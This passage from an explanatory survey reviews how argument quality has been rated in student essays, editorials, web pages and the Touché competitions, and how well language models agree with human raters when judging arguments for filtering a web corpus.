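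Falk and Lapesa's results suggest the same thing. They trained a small add-on module for each of 20 qualities from six datasets, then had a model learn one quality by weighting the modules for the others. For cogency in GAQCorpus, this combination reached a correlation of up to 0.49 without a cogency module, while the cogency module alone reached 0.41. The combination drew mostly on the other GAQCorpus scores. The test deliberately used little training data, about 1,000 texts for GAQCorpus, and related qualities should help predict each other to some extent. Still, if modules for effectiveness and reasonableness predict cogency better than a module trained on cogency, the cogency labels probably contain little information that the other scores lack.

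The same study tested whether the modules help decide when a moderator should step in on a comment in an online forum about public policy. This decision resembles a corpus builder's choice to keep or discard a page. On a scale where 1 is perfect, an ordinary model scored 0.34 at finding the comments that needed a moderator, and one that also used the quality modules scored 0.38. Random guessing scored 0.29, and results varied by about 0.05 between test sets, so the gain may be due to chance.

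The argumentativeness check appears to transfer better than the quality scores, at least on single sentences. Fromm and colleagues classified sentences from web documents as argumentative or not with a model trained only on IBM's quality scores. Its macro-F1 was 0.71, close to the 0.74 of a model trained for that task, although they chose its cut-off using labelled examples from the new dataset. A model trained to identify arguments predicted IBM's quality scores with a correlation of only 0.27.

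Those sentences covered only eight topics, however, and wider tests have been less encouraging. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (2025) compared leading argument-detection models across many datasets and found that a high score on one did not guarantee a high score on another. Some combinations scored above 0.8 on datasets that differed in genre and in their definition of an argument, but these were exceptions. A builder who adds an automatic check before scoring pages would therefore need to test it on pages from the crawl.

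## Student essays and newspaper editorials scored as whole texts

The texts in GAQCorpus are about a paragraph long. Student essays and newspaper editorials run to several hundred words, and researchers have had people grade the argument quality of entire essays and editorials. In both genres, one author or editorial voice usually defends one position, so these are the texts in argument research most similar to an opinion page on the web.

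### One score for an essay's argument

For *Modeling Argument Strength in Student Essays*, Persing and Ng (2015) collected scores for 1,000 essays by university students learning English. Each essay responded to one of ten prompts, such as the claim that prisons should rehabilitate criminals instead of punishing them. Raters gave each essay one score for argument strength, from 1 to 4 in half-point steps. A 4 meant the essay argued strongly for its thesis and would convince most readers, while a 1 meant it made no argument or readers often couldn't tell what the argument was.

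This scale combines qualities that are separate in the 2017 taxonomy, since an essay can argue well without convincing most readers. The lowest score also covers texts that make no argument. Only two essays received it, because the prompts asked for an argument. On a web crawl it would be one of the most common scores, because pages with no argument, such as tax calculators, would get the same score as muddled arguments.

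More than 30 people applied to be raters, and Persing and Ng chose the six whose practice scores came closest to the expected ones. Two raters scored each of 846 essays. Their scores were identical for 26% of the essays, within half a point for 67%, and within a full point for 89%.

These figures are weaker than they look, because most essays scored 2.5 or 3 and raters would often give similar scores by chance. Two scores drawn at random from the final distribution would match 29% of the time and fall within half a point 73% of the time, slightly more often than the real pairs did. This comparison is a little unfair to the raters, because Persing and Ng averaged the two scores when raters disagreed, which pulled the final distribution towards the middle.

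A rough correction is possible. If one rater's scores have variance V and two raters' scores correlate at r, the squared difference between them averages 2V(1 − r), and their average has a variance of V(1 + r)/2. The published percentages put the first quantity at 0.57 or more, and the final scores have a variance of about 0.25. Together these give:

(1 − r) / (1 + r) = 0.57 / (4 × 0.25) = 0.57

So r is about 0.27, or slightly less because 154 essays had only one rater. Even selected raters scoring one genre with known prompts agreed only weakly about the overall strength of an essay's argument.

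The automatic scoring in this study is now outdated. Its predictions correlated at 0.21 with the human scores, which were too noisy for any program to match closely. One of its more useful features was an estimate of whether the student agreed with the prompt, which Persing and Ng could include only because they knew what statement the student was answering.

### Narrower questions, better agreement

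Raters agree much better when the question is narrower. Stab and Gurevych (2017), in *Recognizing Insufficiently Supported Arguments in Argumentative Essays*, asked only whether an argument's premises give enough evidence for its claim. They used 402 student essays with claims and premises already annotated. They treated each of the 1,029 body paragraphs as one argument, because every one contained at least one argument and only 4.3% contained several.

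One student claims that tourism harms the natural habitats of destination countries, and cites the damage visitors do to the Great Barrier Reef. Stab and Gurevych count this argument as insufficient because a single case can't establish a general claim. Another student claims that cloning will benefit people who need transplants, because cloned organs would match the patient's tissue and shorten recovery. This argument counts as sufficient even though the student gives no evidence for either premise, because the raters had to set aside whether the premises were acceptable.

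Three raters worked through 20 arguments together and then judged 433 on their own. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77. In the 2017 study, the best pair of raters reached only 0.44 for local sufficiency. The raters here chose between two answers instead of three, had practised together, and read paragraphs that nearly always contained exactly one argument. They judged 34% of the arguments in the full set insufficient.

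Stab and Gurevych also tried the other two conditions of cogency, relevance and acceptability, on 100 arguments, and rewrote the guidelines several times. Kappa was only 0.44 for relevance and 0.26 for acceptability, which they considered too low for a reliable dataset, so they left both conditions for future work. Failures of either kind were uncommon, which lowers kappa. Acceptability is also hard to judge because raters had to decide whether each premise was a fact or undisputed common knowledge, and they often can't determine that from the essay alone.

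Many of the disagreements about sufficiency involved small words. If a student writes that television "can" harm communication skills, one example is enough, but raters tended to overlook the "can" and mark the argument insufficient. A rubric could fix this with an instruction to check how strong the claim is before counting the evidence. One rater was also more easily satisfied by arguments with many premises. Nevertheless, a model given only the number of words and sentences predicted the final labels no better than one that labeled every argument sufficient.

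The best program in the study, a small neural network, was right 84% of the time, compared with 91% for people. It always misclassified 41 sufficient arguments as insufficient, and 35 of these used examples as evidence. It had apparently learned that words like "instance" often appear alongside weak support, and it marked down arguments that used an example only to illustrate a point they had already supported. A corpus filter that made the same mistake would discard good explanatory writing.

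These judgements concern paragraphs, but *Recognizing the Absence of Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Essays* (Stab and Gurevych, 2016) used the same collection to judge whether a whole essay contains any argument against the author's position. Stab and Gurevych derived the answers from the existing annotations, in which three people had independently marked the arguments in 80 of the essays. Agreement (alpha) was 0.79, just below the usual standard of 0.80. The essays averaged 366 words and punctuation marks, and 62% contained no opposing argument.

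This is the most encouraging result so far for scoring global sufficiency, which had an alpha of only 0.27 in the 2017 study. People can agree on whether a text mentions opposing views, even if they can't agree on how well it answers them. But checking only for a mention is less informative. A student can pass by writing "admittedly, some people disagree" without rebutting anything, and the check doesn't distinguish a fair summary of an objection from a caricature.

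A rule that looked for "Admittedly" or "argue that" did nearly as well as a trained model at detecting whether an essay included arguments against its author's position. The rule was right 71% of the time and the model 76%. The model missed objections that weren't introduced by such phrases, and it mistook some uses of "but" for opposition. Classifying the essay as a whole also worked better (a macro-F1 of 0.71 against 0.65) than first finding every argument and then checking whether any opposed the author, a longer process in which each step can add errors.

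### Do the parts predict the whole?

Scoring a long page piece by piece may not reliably show how good the whole is. Two effective claims may contradict each other, and an essay with a dull opening and one clumsy paragraph may still be convincing.

*A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation* introduces PERSUADE 2.0, the largest resource for testing this. It contains over 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12 on 15 prompts, some written from the students' own knowledge and some from assigned sources. The essays came from a pool of about 600,000 that eight organisations and states provided, according to The Learning Agency's *Improving Student Writing Through AI*. Annotators divided each essay into elements such as claims, evidence, counterclaims and rebuttals, and rated every element as ineffective, adequate or effective. Each essay also has one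 overall score.

A builder could therefore test the idea by predicting an essay's overall score from the average rating of its elements. The test would have to control for length, because longer essays have room for more elements and length has long been a standard predictor of overall essay scores. If the element ratings added little once the word count was known, scoring pages piece by piece would hardly be worth the effort. The test should also compare only essays on the same prompt, since some prompts are easier to write about.

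Few studies that score essays with language models have used PERSUADE. In *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs*, Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues reviewed 46 studies published between 2022 and 2025, and only one used it. The review excluded studies that score arguments without scoring the essay, so work on PERSUADE's elements alone would not be counted.

Persing and Ng's experiments give some indirect evidence that an essay's claims and premises help predict the score people give the whole essay. Their system estimated how many claims and premises each essay contained and how many of its paragraphs had any. When they removed this information, the correlation with human scores on their development essays fell from 0.34 to 0.27, a bigger drop than for any other kind of information. But longer essays tend to contain more claims, and the system counted claims and premises without judging how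 good they were.

How an essay's parts fit together may matter as much as their number or quality. Crossley, Tian and Wan, in *Argumentation Features and Essay Quality*, treated the relationships between elements, and the distance between them in the essay, as possible predictors of its rating alongside counts. Averaging element ratings loses both, because reordering the elements doesn't change the average. Carlile, Gurrapadi and colleagues (2018), in *Give Me More Feedback*, scored the persuasiveness of an intermediate unit, the argument, along with features of its components that might explain the score. For a web page, an argument is probably a more sensible unit than a sentence or an element, though anyone building a scorer would still need a rule for combining the argument scores into a page score.

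### What essay traits measure

In much recent work, language models score essays on separate qualities, which teachers call traits. Favero and colleagues found that models often reach substantial agreement with human raters. Most of the traits have little to do with argument, however, so this agreement does not show that models can score longer arguments well.

The reviewed studies used 29 sets of essays, with 82 differently named traits. Favero and colleagues sorted these traits into the categories that Romberg's team had built on the 2017 taxonomy, and allowed a trait to belong to more than one. On average, 86% of a dataset's traits fell under effectiveness, 25% under reasonableness and 5% under cogency. The effectiveness traits mostly concerned grammar, vocabulary and organisation. Traits matching clarity and arrangement appeared in every dataset that had traits, while those matching credibility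 and emotional appeal were rare.

Traits with the same name can measure different things. Nine of the datasets score "Content", but one rubric requires arguments to be complete and on topic, while another also requires them to be clear and backed by supporting details. A model's content scores that agree well with teachers' may therefore reflect evidence or only relevance, depending on the rubric.

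The datasets were also narrow. Of those with a known number of prompts, 44% had just one, so all the students in each answered the same question. Favero and colleagues report that results changed with the wording of the instructions, the spread of scores and the students' proficiency, and that some studies found signs of bias against certain writing styles and first languages. Such bias would be a serious problem on the web, where much careful argument in English comes from people who learned it as adults.

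Information about how people usually score essays helps a model score them. Sanghi (2026), in *Prompt Design for LLM Essay Scoring*, tried three sets of instructions on 5,099 elements from PERSUADE. In one set, Sanghi told the model that most elements in practice are merely adequate. To give a model equivalent advice about a web crawl, people would first have to rate a sample of its pages.

### Editorials and their readers' politics

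Essay raters judge a student's work against a standard. In *Challenge or Empower* (2018), El Baff, Wachsmuth and colleagues instead asked readers how a text had affected them. They argued that editorials rarely change anyone's mind completely and often rely on anecdote and implication, so a good one should make opponents reconsider and help supporters argue better.

They selected 1,000 *New York Times* editorials from 2005 to 2007, each 450 to 650 words long to limit the effect of length on the ratings. Their 24 readers were Americans with at least a bachelor's degree, 12 liberal and 12 conservative according to a Pew Research Center quiz. Three liberals and three conservatives read each editorial without seeing its title or source. They answered the question "How did the news editorial affect you?" on a five-point scale from "strongly challenging" to "strongly reinforcing", with "no effect"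 as the midpoint.

| Effect on the reader | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged their view | 11% | 12% |
| No effect | 24% | 43% |
| Reinforced their view | 65% | 46% |

Although the *Times* leans left, its editorials challenged liberals and conservatives equally often. Conservatives were much more likely to report no effect. Readers who answered "no effect" mainly said either that they already had a view and found the editorial weak, or that they had no view and no interest in the subject. The second reason is not evidence about the quality of the argument.

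Readers said in only 68 of the 6,000 responses that an editorial had reversed their position. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes this 1% of responses as 1% of all editorials. Just one editorial changed the minds of most readers in either group.

Agreement was low among liberals (alpha = 0.32) and among conservatives (0.29), and lower among all six readers (0.16). Even the alphas within each group may be too high. On the simpler question of whether an editorial had any effect, all three liberals agreed 48% of the time, while random answers in the same proportions would agree 46% of the time. All three conservatives agreed 31% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. Agreement so close to chance is hard to reconcile with the alphas of 0.30 and 0.32 that the paper reports for this question.

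Politics therefore explains part of the disagreement, but people with similar politics also reacted very differently to the same editorial. With only 12 readers in each group, each judging 250 editorials, a few conservatives who were easily bored could account for much of the gap between the groups. Few argument datasets allow this kind of comparison. Romberg and colleagues found that only five of their 103 datasets used raters chosen to balance some characteristic, such as politics or gender, and that 45 gave no information about who the raters were.

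El Baff and colleagues then graded each editorial by its effect on the majority of each group.

| Effect on the two groups | Quality | Editorials |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged both | High | 4 |
| Challenged one, reinforced the other | High | 37 |
| Reinforced both | Medium | 338 |
| Challenged one, no effect on the other | Medium | 19 |
| Reinforced one, no effect on the other | Low | 296 |
| No effect on either | Low | 76 |

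The table covers 770 editorials, because for the other 230 at least one group had no majority. The 41 high-quality editorials are about 5% of those in the table and 4% of the full thousand. One of them, about the New York police shooting of Sean Bell, an unarmed man, challenged the views of conservatives and reinforced those of liberals.

The grades are hard to accept as measures of argument. An editorial that reinforces both groups gets a medium grade because it supposedly clarifies two opposing positions, but the simpler explanation is that both groups agreed with it. Political leanings were only a stand-in for readers' views on each issue, and many editorials concern matters that don't divide people by party. One editorial that affected nobody, about the pleasure of cool June evenings after a hot spell, received the lowest grade although it barely argues for anything. Some texts need to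 be checked for whether they argue, even in a genre meant for argument.

A corpus builder could not reproduce this method, since it requires readers from both sides of every issue. It is still a useful warning about any rubric that asks whether a text would persuade, because the answer depends heavily on an imagined reader, and the judge has to supply that reader if the rubric doesn't describe one. Judgments of whether the evidence supports the claim depend less on the reader's own position, and Stab and Gurevych's raters could make them consistently.

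### What an arbitrary web page lacks

The essay raters knew what question each student was answering, so they knew which evidence was relevant and which objections to expect. An editorial usually makes its issue clear in its text, and El Baff's readers managed without the title. Many web pages have neither a known question nor a clear issue. A page that lists the side effects of a drug could be a warning against taking it or a neutral reference, and a judge who guesses wrong will look for support for a claim the page doesn't make.

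Knowing the genre also made the texts easier to divide into arguments. Stab and Gurevych could treat each paragraph as an argument because students learn to write essays that way. News sites often put each sentence in its own paragraph, and a crawler may save a menu or a cookie notice as a paragraph. Applying the same rule to web pages would count many paragraphs as arguments even though they contain no claim.

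Having one author matters most for the check on opposing arguments, because a text can only contain an argument against its author's position if it has one author and one position. Strangers in a forum thread often contradict each other, so the page would pass the check even if none of them had considered an objection to their own view. A news report that quotes two politicians would also pass, although neither answers the other.

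Training is the only condition that a builder can largely recreate. Stab and Gurevych used 64 arguments to refine their guidelines and 20 more for practice sessions, and a builder could do the same with pages from the crawl before asking a language model to score any. But the guidelines would need to cover many more kinds of text. A signed opinion column or a personal blog post on one issue is similar enough to an essay that these methods are worth trying, if the crawler has kept the headline and separated the text from readers' comments.

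## Which web pages argue, and how assessors graded them

The share of web pages that contain arguments depends on how researchers collect the pages and what they count as an argument. Linguists have sorted web pages into registers, or kinds of text, such as news reports and how-to guides. *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) uses the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), which has nearly 50,000 texts covering the full range of the open web. Two of CORE's eight main registers, Opinion and Informational persuasion, are close to argument.

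The shares of these registers vary by language. *Beyond the English Web* (2021) compares CORE with similar collections in Finnish, French and Swedish. Informational persuasion is among the four most common classes in those three languages but relatively uncommon in English. Opinion is notably more common in English and Finnish than in French and Swedish.

Anyone building a corpus from a plain crawl should expect less argument than in one built from links that people recommended. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) applied a genre classifier to OpenWebText, which contains pages that at least three Reddit users had upvoted, and to ukWac, a crawl of British sites. OpenWebText leans clearly towards argument, with many opinion columns, political blogs and discussion forums, while ukWac has far more advertising and shopping pages.

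Register is only a rough guide to argument, though. A restaurant review can give an opinion without any reasons, and a forum thread full of reasons belongs to a different register, Interactive discussion. Even texts about controversies often don't argue. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016) gathered 5,444 documents on six controversial topics, and many of the 50 forum posts and comments in a trial sample contained no argumentation. Three annotators then sorted 990 posts and comments by whether they were persuasive. Their agreement was 0.59 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. That is below the usual standard, but people seem to agree better on whether a text argues than on how well it argues.

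The definition of an argument can greatly change how many texts count as argumentative. *What Pulls the Strings?*, the study of usability discussions, examined 304 threads about five open-source programs and counted a text as argumentative if it contained a claim, a premise or both. On average, 93.7% of opening posts and 69.3% of comments qualified, but only 61.9% of those posts and 46.0% of those comments had both. Requiring both would lower the shares to roughly 58% of all opening posts and a third of all comments.

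### Pages that only partly argue

Many pages belong to more than one register. A patient's blog post might describe a hospital stay for ten paragraphs and then argue for two that the hospital needs more nurses. In CORE and its sister collections, such pages are called hybrids and have several labels. A yes-or-no check for argument works poorly on hybrids, because if the page is kept, a judge will score ten paragraphs of story for cogency, and if it is dropped, the builder may lose a good argument.

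Allowing several labels only partly solves the problem, because "Narrative and Opinion" doesn't show how much of the page is opinion. Each combination of labels is also rare, according to *Beyond the English Web*, so a classifier has few examples of each to learn from. The proportion of argumentative sentences would be more useful to a builder than a yes-or-no label, because the builder could choose a cut-off.

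### Arguments without their pages

ArgumenText, a search engine that Christian Stab and colleagues presented in 2018, avoided hybrids by looking for sentences instead of pages. When a user enters a topic, the system fetches matching pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and a neural network extracts the arguments about that topic (Bondarenko, Fröbe and colleagues, *Overview of Touché 2020*, 2020). An earlier search engine, args.me, didn't need this extraction step because it used only debate portals, where the layout already marks claims and reasons.

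Extracting sentences works well for a page that argues in only two of its twelve paragraphs. However, a reader who sees only an extracted sentence can't tell whether the author answered the obvious objection in the next paragraph or withdrew the claim at the end. Arrangement and global sufficiency are properties of the longer text, so assessors can't grade them from the extracts. ArgumenText shows that a program can search a crawl for arguments, but it provides no page scores for a corpus builder to learn from.

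### What the Touché assessors graded

Touché, a series of competitions in argument search, produced grades for whole web pages. The organisers publish 50 questions per task, teams submit ranked lists of results, and people grade the results near the top. The unit they grade has changed several times.

In 2020, the organisers collected grades for relevance only. Crowd workers judged 5,262 texts from debate portals, first deciding whether each was an argument, and student volunteers judged 1,783 web pages. Bondarenko, Gienapp and colleagues added a grade for quality the next year (*Overview of Touché 2021*, 2021). *Overview of Touché 2022* (2022) reports that the graded units then changed to gists of debates, passages from web pages, and images. The debate task alone had 6,930 judgments of relevance, coherence and quality, for which assessors graded pairs of sentences. Bondarenko, Fröbe and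 colleagues returned to whole pages in 2023 (*Overview of Touché 2023*, 2023).

| Edition | Unit | Number graded | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Web page | 1,783 | 0.46 | Not graded |
| 2021 | Debate-portal argument | 3,711 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 2021 | Web page | 2,076 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 2023 | Web page | 747 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The grades in the table run from 0 to 2, except that assessors could also mark a debate-portal argument as spam. For relevance, 0 means not relevant, 1 means relevant and 2 means highly relevant. For the quality of a web page, 2 is high, 1 is average or sufficient, and 0 means either low quality or no arguments, which is the same flaw as in the lowest score for student essays. Among the schemes so far, the 2,823 pages with quality grades are the closest to training data for a page scorer, but a builder can't use them to train it to tell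 bad arguments from no arguments.

The quality grade also mainly covers how well a page is written. The organisers call it rhetorical quality and cite the 2017 taxonomy, but they explain it as "well-writtenness". In 2023, assessors considered whether the page contained arguments in a good style, whether its sentences were well formed and easy to follow, and whether it had profanity or typos. Touché's *Argument Retrieval for Controversial Questions 2021* adds that formal language is preferable to informal. These criteria overlap with clarity and appropriateness, but none concerns whether the premises are believable or support the conclusion, so a page that argues fluently from false premises could get full marks.

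The agreement figures come from small practice rounds before the real grading. In 2021, eight volunteers all graded the same 15 debate-portal arguments and 15 web pages. They agreed less about the quality of the pages (0.22) than of the arguments (0.39). Whole pages may be harder to grade, but 15 texts are too few to be sure. In 2023, four people graded 20 pages, and their agreement was 0.34. The assessors discussed their disagreements after each practice round, but nobody measured whether this helped. In the real grading, only one person graded the results for each question.

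### Relevance and quality

The published results allow a rough comparison of the relevance and quality grades, because Touché gives each system a separate nDCG score for each. nDCG compares a system's ranking with the best possible ranking of the graded texts. The top results count most, and a perfect score is 1.

Across the 22 systems that searched debate portals in 2021, relevance and quality scores correlate at 0.89, taking each team's most relevant submission. The correlation is high mostly because the five weakest systems did badly on both. Among the other 17, it is only 0.20. One team reached the highest quality score (0.841) by filtering out texts that weren't arguments and predicting the quality of the rest, but it scored 0.639 for relevance. The team with the highest relevance score (0.720) scored 0.809 for quality.

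On web pages, the relevance and quality scores ranked seven systems in almost the same order, with only the top two changing places. The instructions to assessors probably explain part of this. For the question "Should I major in philosophy or psychology?", assessors had to treat university advertisements and plain descriptions of the subjects as irrelevant because they give no pros or cons. These pages would also get a 0 for quality because they contain no arguments. Even in 2020, when there was no quality grade, the organisers told assessors not to call a page highly relevant unless it offered well-formulated evidence. These comparisons use averages per system, so the two scores could be more or less closely related for individual pages.

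Competing teams also tested ideas that a corpus builder might try. In 2021, the system with the highest quality score used the share of argumentative sentences on each page as one of several signals. It scored 0.688, compared with 0.636 for ChatNoir, an ordinary search engine used as the baseline. In 2020, another team reduced each of ChatNoir's top 20 pages to its claims and premises before ranking them again. The new ranking scored 0.567 for relevance, compared with 0.568 for the full pages in their original order. The claims and premises were apparently enough to find relevant pages, but they may not have been enough to judge quality, which nobody graded that year.

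A third system, from one of the 2020 teams, shows how an argumentativeness check can go wrong. The team trained the check on 3,000 debate-portal texts as examples of argument and 3,000 web pages as examples of its absence. But it had found those web pages by searching for the same controversial questions, so many of them must have contained arguments. The program could do well in training just by learning to recognize debate-portal texts. The system scored 0.446, well below the baseline, but it also reordered pages in two other ways that may have caused the low score.

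In 2021, near-duplicates made up 11.6% of the top results from the web crawl and 1.1% of those from debate portals. Removing them before sampling pages for human grading keeps assessors from grading the same text twice.

### A codebook for usability complaints

*What Pulls the Strings?* applied the whole 2017 taxonomy to a new kind of web text: threads from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and users report problems with it. In one thread, a user complains that a text editor has no keyboard shortcut for a common action. Someone replies that there is a hidden one, and the user answers that it should be visible and adjustable.

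The researchers kept all the dimensions except overall quality, which they calculated by adding up the sub-dimension ratings. Two of them went through 25 threads and defined high, medium and low ratings of each sub-dimension for usability discussions. They judged global relevance, for instance, by whether the argument "provides valuable solutions or insights."

They also had to choose a dominant argument to score in each text, because 403 of the 1,095 argumentative posts and comments contained more than one argument. If the title of an opening post stated a claim, that claim and its premises were the dominant argument. Otherwise they decided from the context, and usually chose the first or last claim. Scoring only the dominant argument avoids averaging over several, but it discards the others, and choosing one would be much harder on a long page without an informative title.

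One researcher then scored 285 opening posts and 351 comments from the longest threads. A second coder, who had helped with an earlier stage of the project, applied the codebook to a sample of 61 threads, which produced the average kappa of 0.77. The table shows the range across the five projects in how often arguments got the highest rating, next to the majority scores from the 2017 study.

| Dimension | Opening posts rated high | Comments rated high | 2017 debate posts rated high |
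|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 46–68% | 29–44% | 8% |
| Effectiveness | 8–25% | 6–23% | 3% |
| Reasonableness | 38–53% | 10–32% | 6% |
| Global sufficiency | 35–51% | 15–30% | 0.3% |

The codebook probably set an easier standard for answering objections. People who report software problems may argue better than people on debate portals, but they are unlikely to be so much better at this. Some of the codebook's scores also seem to depend on features that are easy to see. Every post with high cogency contained a premise, and 96.8% of those with low cogency had none. If a cogency score mostly records whether the author gave any reason, two coders will naturally agree on it. A corpus builder could get similar agreement the same way, but the score would no longer separate good reasons from bad ones.

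On average, 61% of the premises in these opening posts were screenshots, links, code or attached files, and arguments with this kind of support tended to score higher for cogency and reasonableness. A crawler that saves only the words would drop many of the screenshots, so a judge would see a claim with no support.

Arguments in comments generally scored lower than those in opening posts, though one project had mixed results. A web crawl would store a post and its comments as one document, so a single page score would cover both a well-supported complaint and replies that offer no reasons.

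The researchers also checked whether better arguments had more effect. In two projects, posts with high effectiveness got more reactions, many of them thumbs-up, and in a third, posts with high reasonableness led to a quicker resolution. With three qualities, five outcomes and five projects, there were 75 possible links, and about four would look significant by chance alone. The reasonableness result could easily be one of them. The two effectiveness results are statistically stronger, and they make sense because a thumbs-up is a fair sign that a reader was persuaded.

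### The question behind the page

Touché assessors graded each page against a specific question, which came with a description of the person asking it and a note on what would count as relevant. For "Are social networking sites good for our society?", a page had to discuss effects on society to be highly relevant, while a page about effects on individuals was only relevant. An article on how social media harms teenagers' sleep would get a middling grade for that question, but it might have got the top grade if the question had been whether parents should limit their children's screen time.

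Bondarenko and colleagues note that topical relevance corresponds to global relevance in the 2017 taxonomy, which is part of dialectical quality. Assessing it therefore requires a question as well as a page, and a crawled page comes without one. Other projects also supply a question or a substitute for one. In *ConQRet* (2024), a language model that rates arguments on fifteen dimensions receives the controversial topic along with each argument. GAQCorpus took a claim from the title, question or star rating, and GitHub threads have titles that often state the complaint.

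A builder could ask a judge to work out the question from the page. That would help with local relevance and sufficiency, which require only a conclusion, and it would give the judge some idea of which objections to expect. It wouldn't help with global relevance, because almost any page is relevant to a question derived from it. The article on teenagers' sleep would score well for "Does social media harm teenagers' sleep?", and a page about the best colour for a garden shed would score just as well for its own question.

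## Language models as judges of argument quality

An LLM judge works from at most a page of instructions and whatever it learned in training. The three experts who rated the 2017 debate posts, by contrast, had helped write the definitions and had practised on other texts.

Wachsmuth and colleagues argued in a 2024 survey that models trained to follow instructions can combine knowledge from many contexts, which should make their quality ratings substantially more reliable (as reported in *Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication*, Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh, 2025). Applying the taxonomy requires such knowledge, because a rater must know something about the subject to tell whether a premise is believable or which objections an author should have foreseen. A small classifier trained on 304 posts learns very little of that.

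### Putting the definitions into a prompt

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* was an early test of the idea, in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 rated the 304 posts. Each prompt gave the issue, the author's side, the post and the definition of one dimension. The model answered 3 (high), 2 (medium), 1 (low) or "cannot judge", so scoring one post on every dimension took fifteen prompts. In some versions of the prompt, the model also had to explain its score.

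The researchers wrote a second, plainer set of definitions for 108 undergraduates who rated the same posts. The original definition of local acceptability refers to a premise that is worthy of being believed, while the students read "The reasons are individually believable: they could be true." The students also saw a conclusion, such as "TV is not better than books", instead of an issue and a side.

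The models received both the experts' and the students' definitions, and the wording shifted their scores. GPT-3.5 mostly gave medium scores with the experts' definitions and gave high scores more often with the students'. A corpus builder who simplified a rubric halfway through a project would therefore keep a different share of pages at the same cut-off.

### Consistent judges

The researchers ran each prompt three times and treated the runs as three raters. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for some of the dimensions. The models' figures are from the prompts that used the experts' definitions, without explanations.

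| Dimension | Three experts | Three students | GPT-3.5, three runs | PaLM 2, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Local sufficiency | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Effectiveness | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Appropriateness | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Reasonableness | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Global sufficiency | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Overall quality | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.97 |

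The students seem to agree with one another slightly better than the experts do on several dimensions, but the comparison is biased in their favor because, when more than three students had rated a post, the researchers kept the three whose scores agreed best.

Each model's scores agree across repeated runs far better than different people's scores agree with each other, but this doesn't make the model's scores right. A model that applies the wrong definition of cogency would repeat the mistake every time. The researchers also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to a low 0.3. PaLM 2's consistency fell to between 0.76 and 0.78 across all dimensions when it had to explain its scores, perhaps because each run produced different reasons.

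Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh show how far consistency and accuracy can diverge. They had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 score 2,184 arguments for strength, specificity, persuasiveness and objectivity. Company representatives made these arguments when answering questions in earnings calls at Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft. The prompt defined each score. For example, an argument could get a strength of 0 if its claim had only one, doubtful premise, while a 1 required at least two premises.

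GPT-4o's three runs at a temperature of 0.3 agreed on strength with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, the highest in the study, but its strength scores matched the human scores for only 51% of arguments. Llama 3.1 was the least consistent of the three models but came closest to the human scores, matching 64% of them across the four dimensions, compared with 61% for Gemma 2 and 54% for GPT-4o. These percentages include chance matches, and objectivity has only two possible scores, so guessing would get about half of those right.

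### Agreement with experts

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* compared the models with people only on posts where all three experts, or all three students, had given the same score. For the experts, this left 53 to 136 posts, depending on the dimension. PaLM 2's highest alpha on these posts was 0.71, for both appropriateness and global relevance. Unanimous posts are presumably easier to score, which may explain why these alphas are far higher than the experts' agreement with one another.

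GPT-3.5 disagreed systematically with the experts on local and global sufficiency, probably because it was more lenient. The experts gave most posts the lowest score on both dimensions, while GPT-3.5 tended to give scores in the middle of the scale. The crowd workers of 2017 also had trouble with these dimensions. Leniency on sufficiency is the first thing to check when filtering for well-supported arguments, because a judge that gives middling scores to unsupported claims will let most of them through.

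Another experiment in the same study allows a fairer estimate of how well PaLM 2 matches an expert. The researchers added its runs to the three experts' ratings one at a time. Alpha was 0.40 for the experts alone, fell to 0.37 with the first run, and then rose with each further run to 0.40, 0.44, 0.47 and 0.50. They conclude that the model can significantly improve agreement. However, with five runs, 10 of the 28 pairs of raters consist of two runs of the same model.

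If alpha is roughly the average agreement over all pairs of raters, three numbers reproduce the whole series: 0.40 between two experts, 0.76 between two runs and 0.34 between an expert and a run. With five runs, for instance:

(3 × 0.40 + 10 × 0.76 + 15 × 0.34) / 28 = 0.50

The rise therefore comes from agreement among the model's own ratings. But the 0.34 still supports using the model as a judge, because it is not far below the 0.40 between experts. The same calculation gives an agreement of only about 0.15 between a student and an expert.

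All these figures pool the fifteen dimensions, so some of the agreement arises simply because rebuttals usually score low and relevance usually scores high. On individual dimensions, the experts' alpha averages 0.30. The posts and their scores had been public for years, so either model may have seen them in training.

### From wins to scores

When texts are rated one at a time, each judge must decide what "medium" means, so Gienapp and colleagues had people compare texts in pairs. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, from May 2026, tested 12 open-weight models with 7 to 104 billion parameters on these comparisons. The 1,271 arguments come from debate portals, cover 20 topics and are mostly a few sentences long. For each of 13,952 pairs, a crowd worker had chosen the better argument or declared a tie, separately for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality.

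The Bradley-Terry model turns such wins and losses into scores. It gives every argument a strength γ, a positive number, and assumes that the chance of argument i beating argument j is:

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

The method then finds the strengths that make the recorded results most probable. Suppose X beats Y in three of four comparisons, and Y beats Z in two of three. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit both results. They also give X a six-in-seven chance of beating Z, although nobody has compared those two. This is why about 11 pairs per argument are enough to rank all the arguments on a topic. The 2026 study counted a tie as one win for each side.

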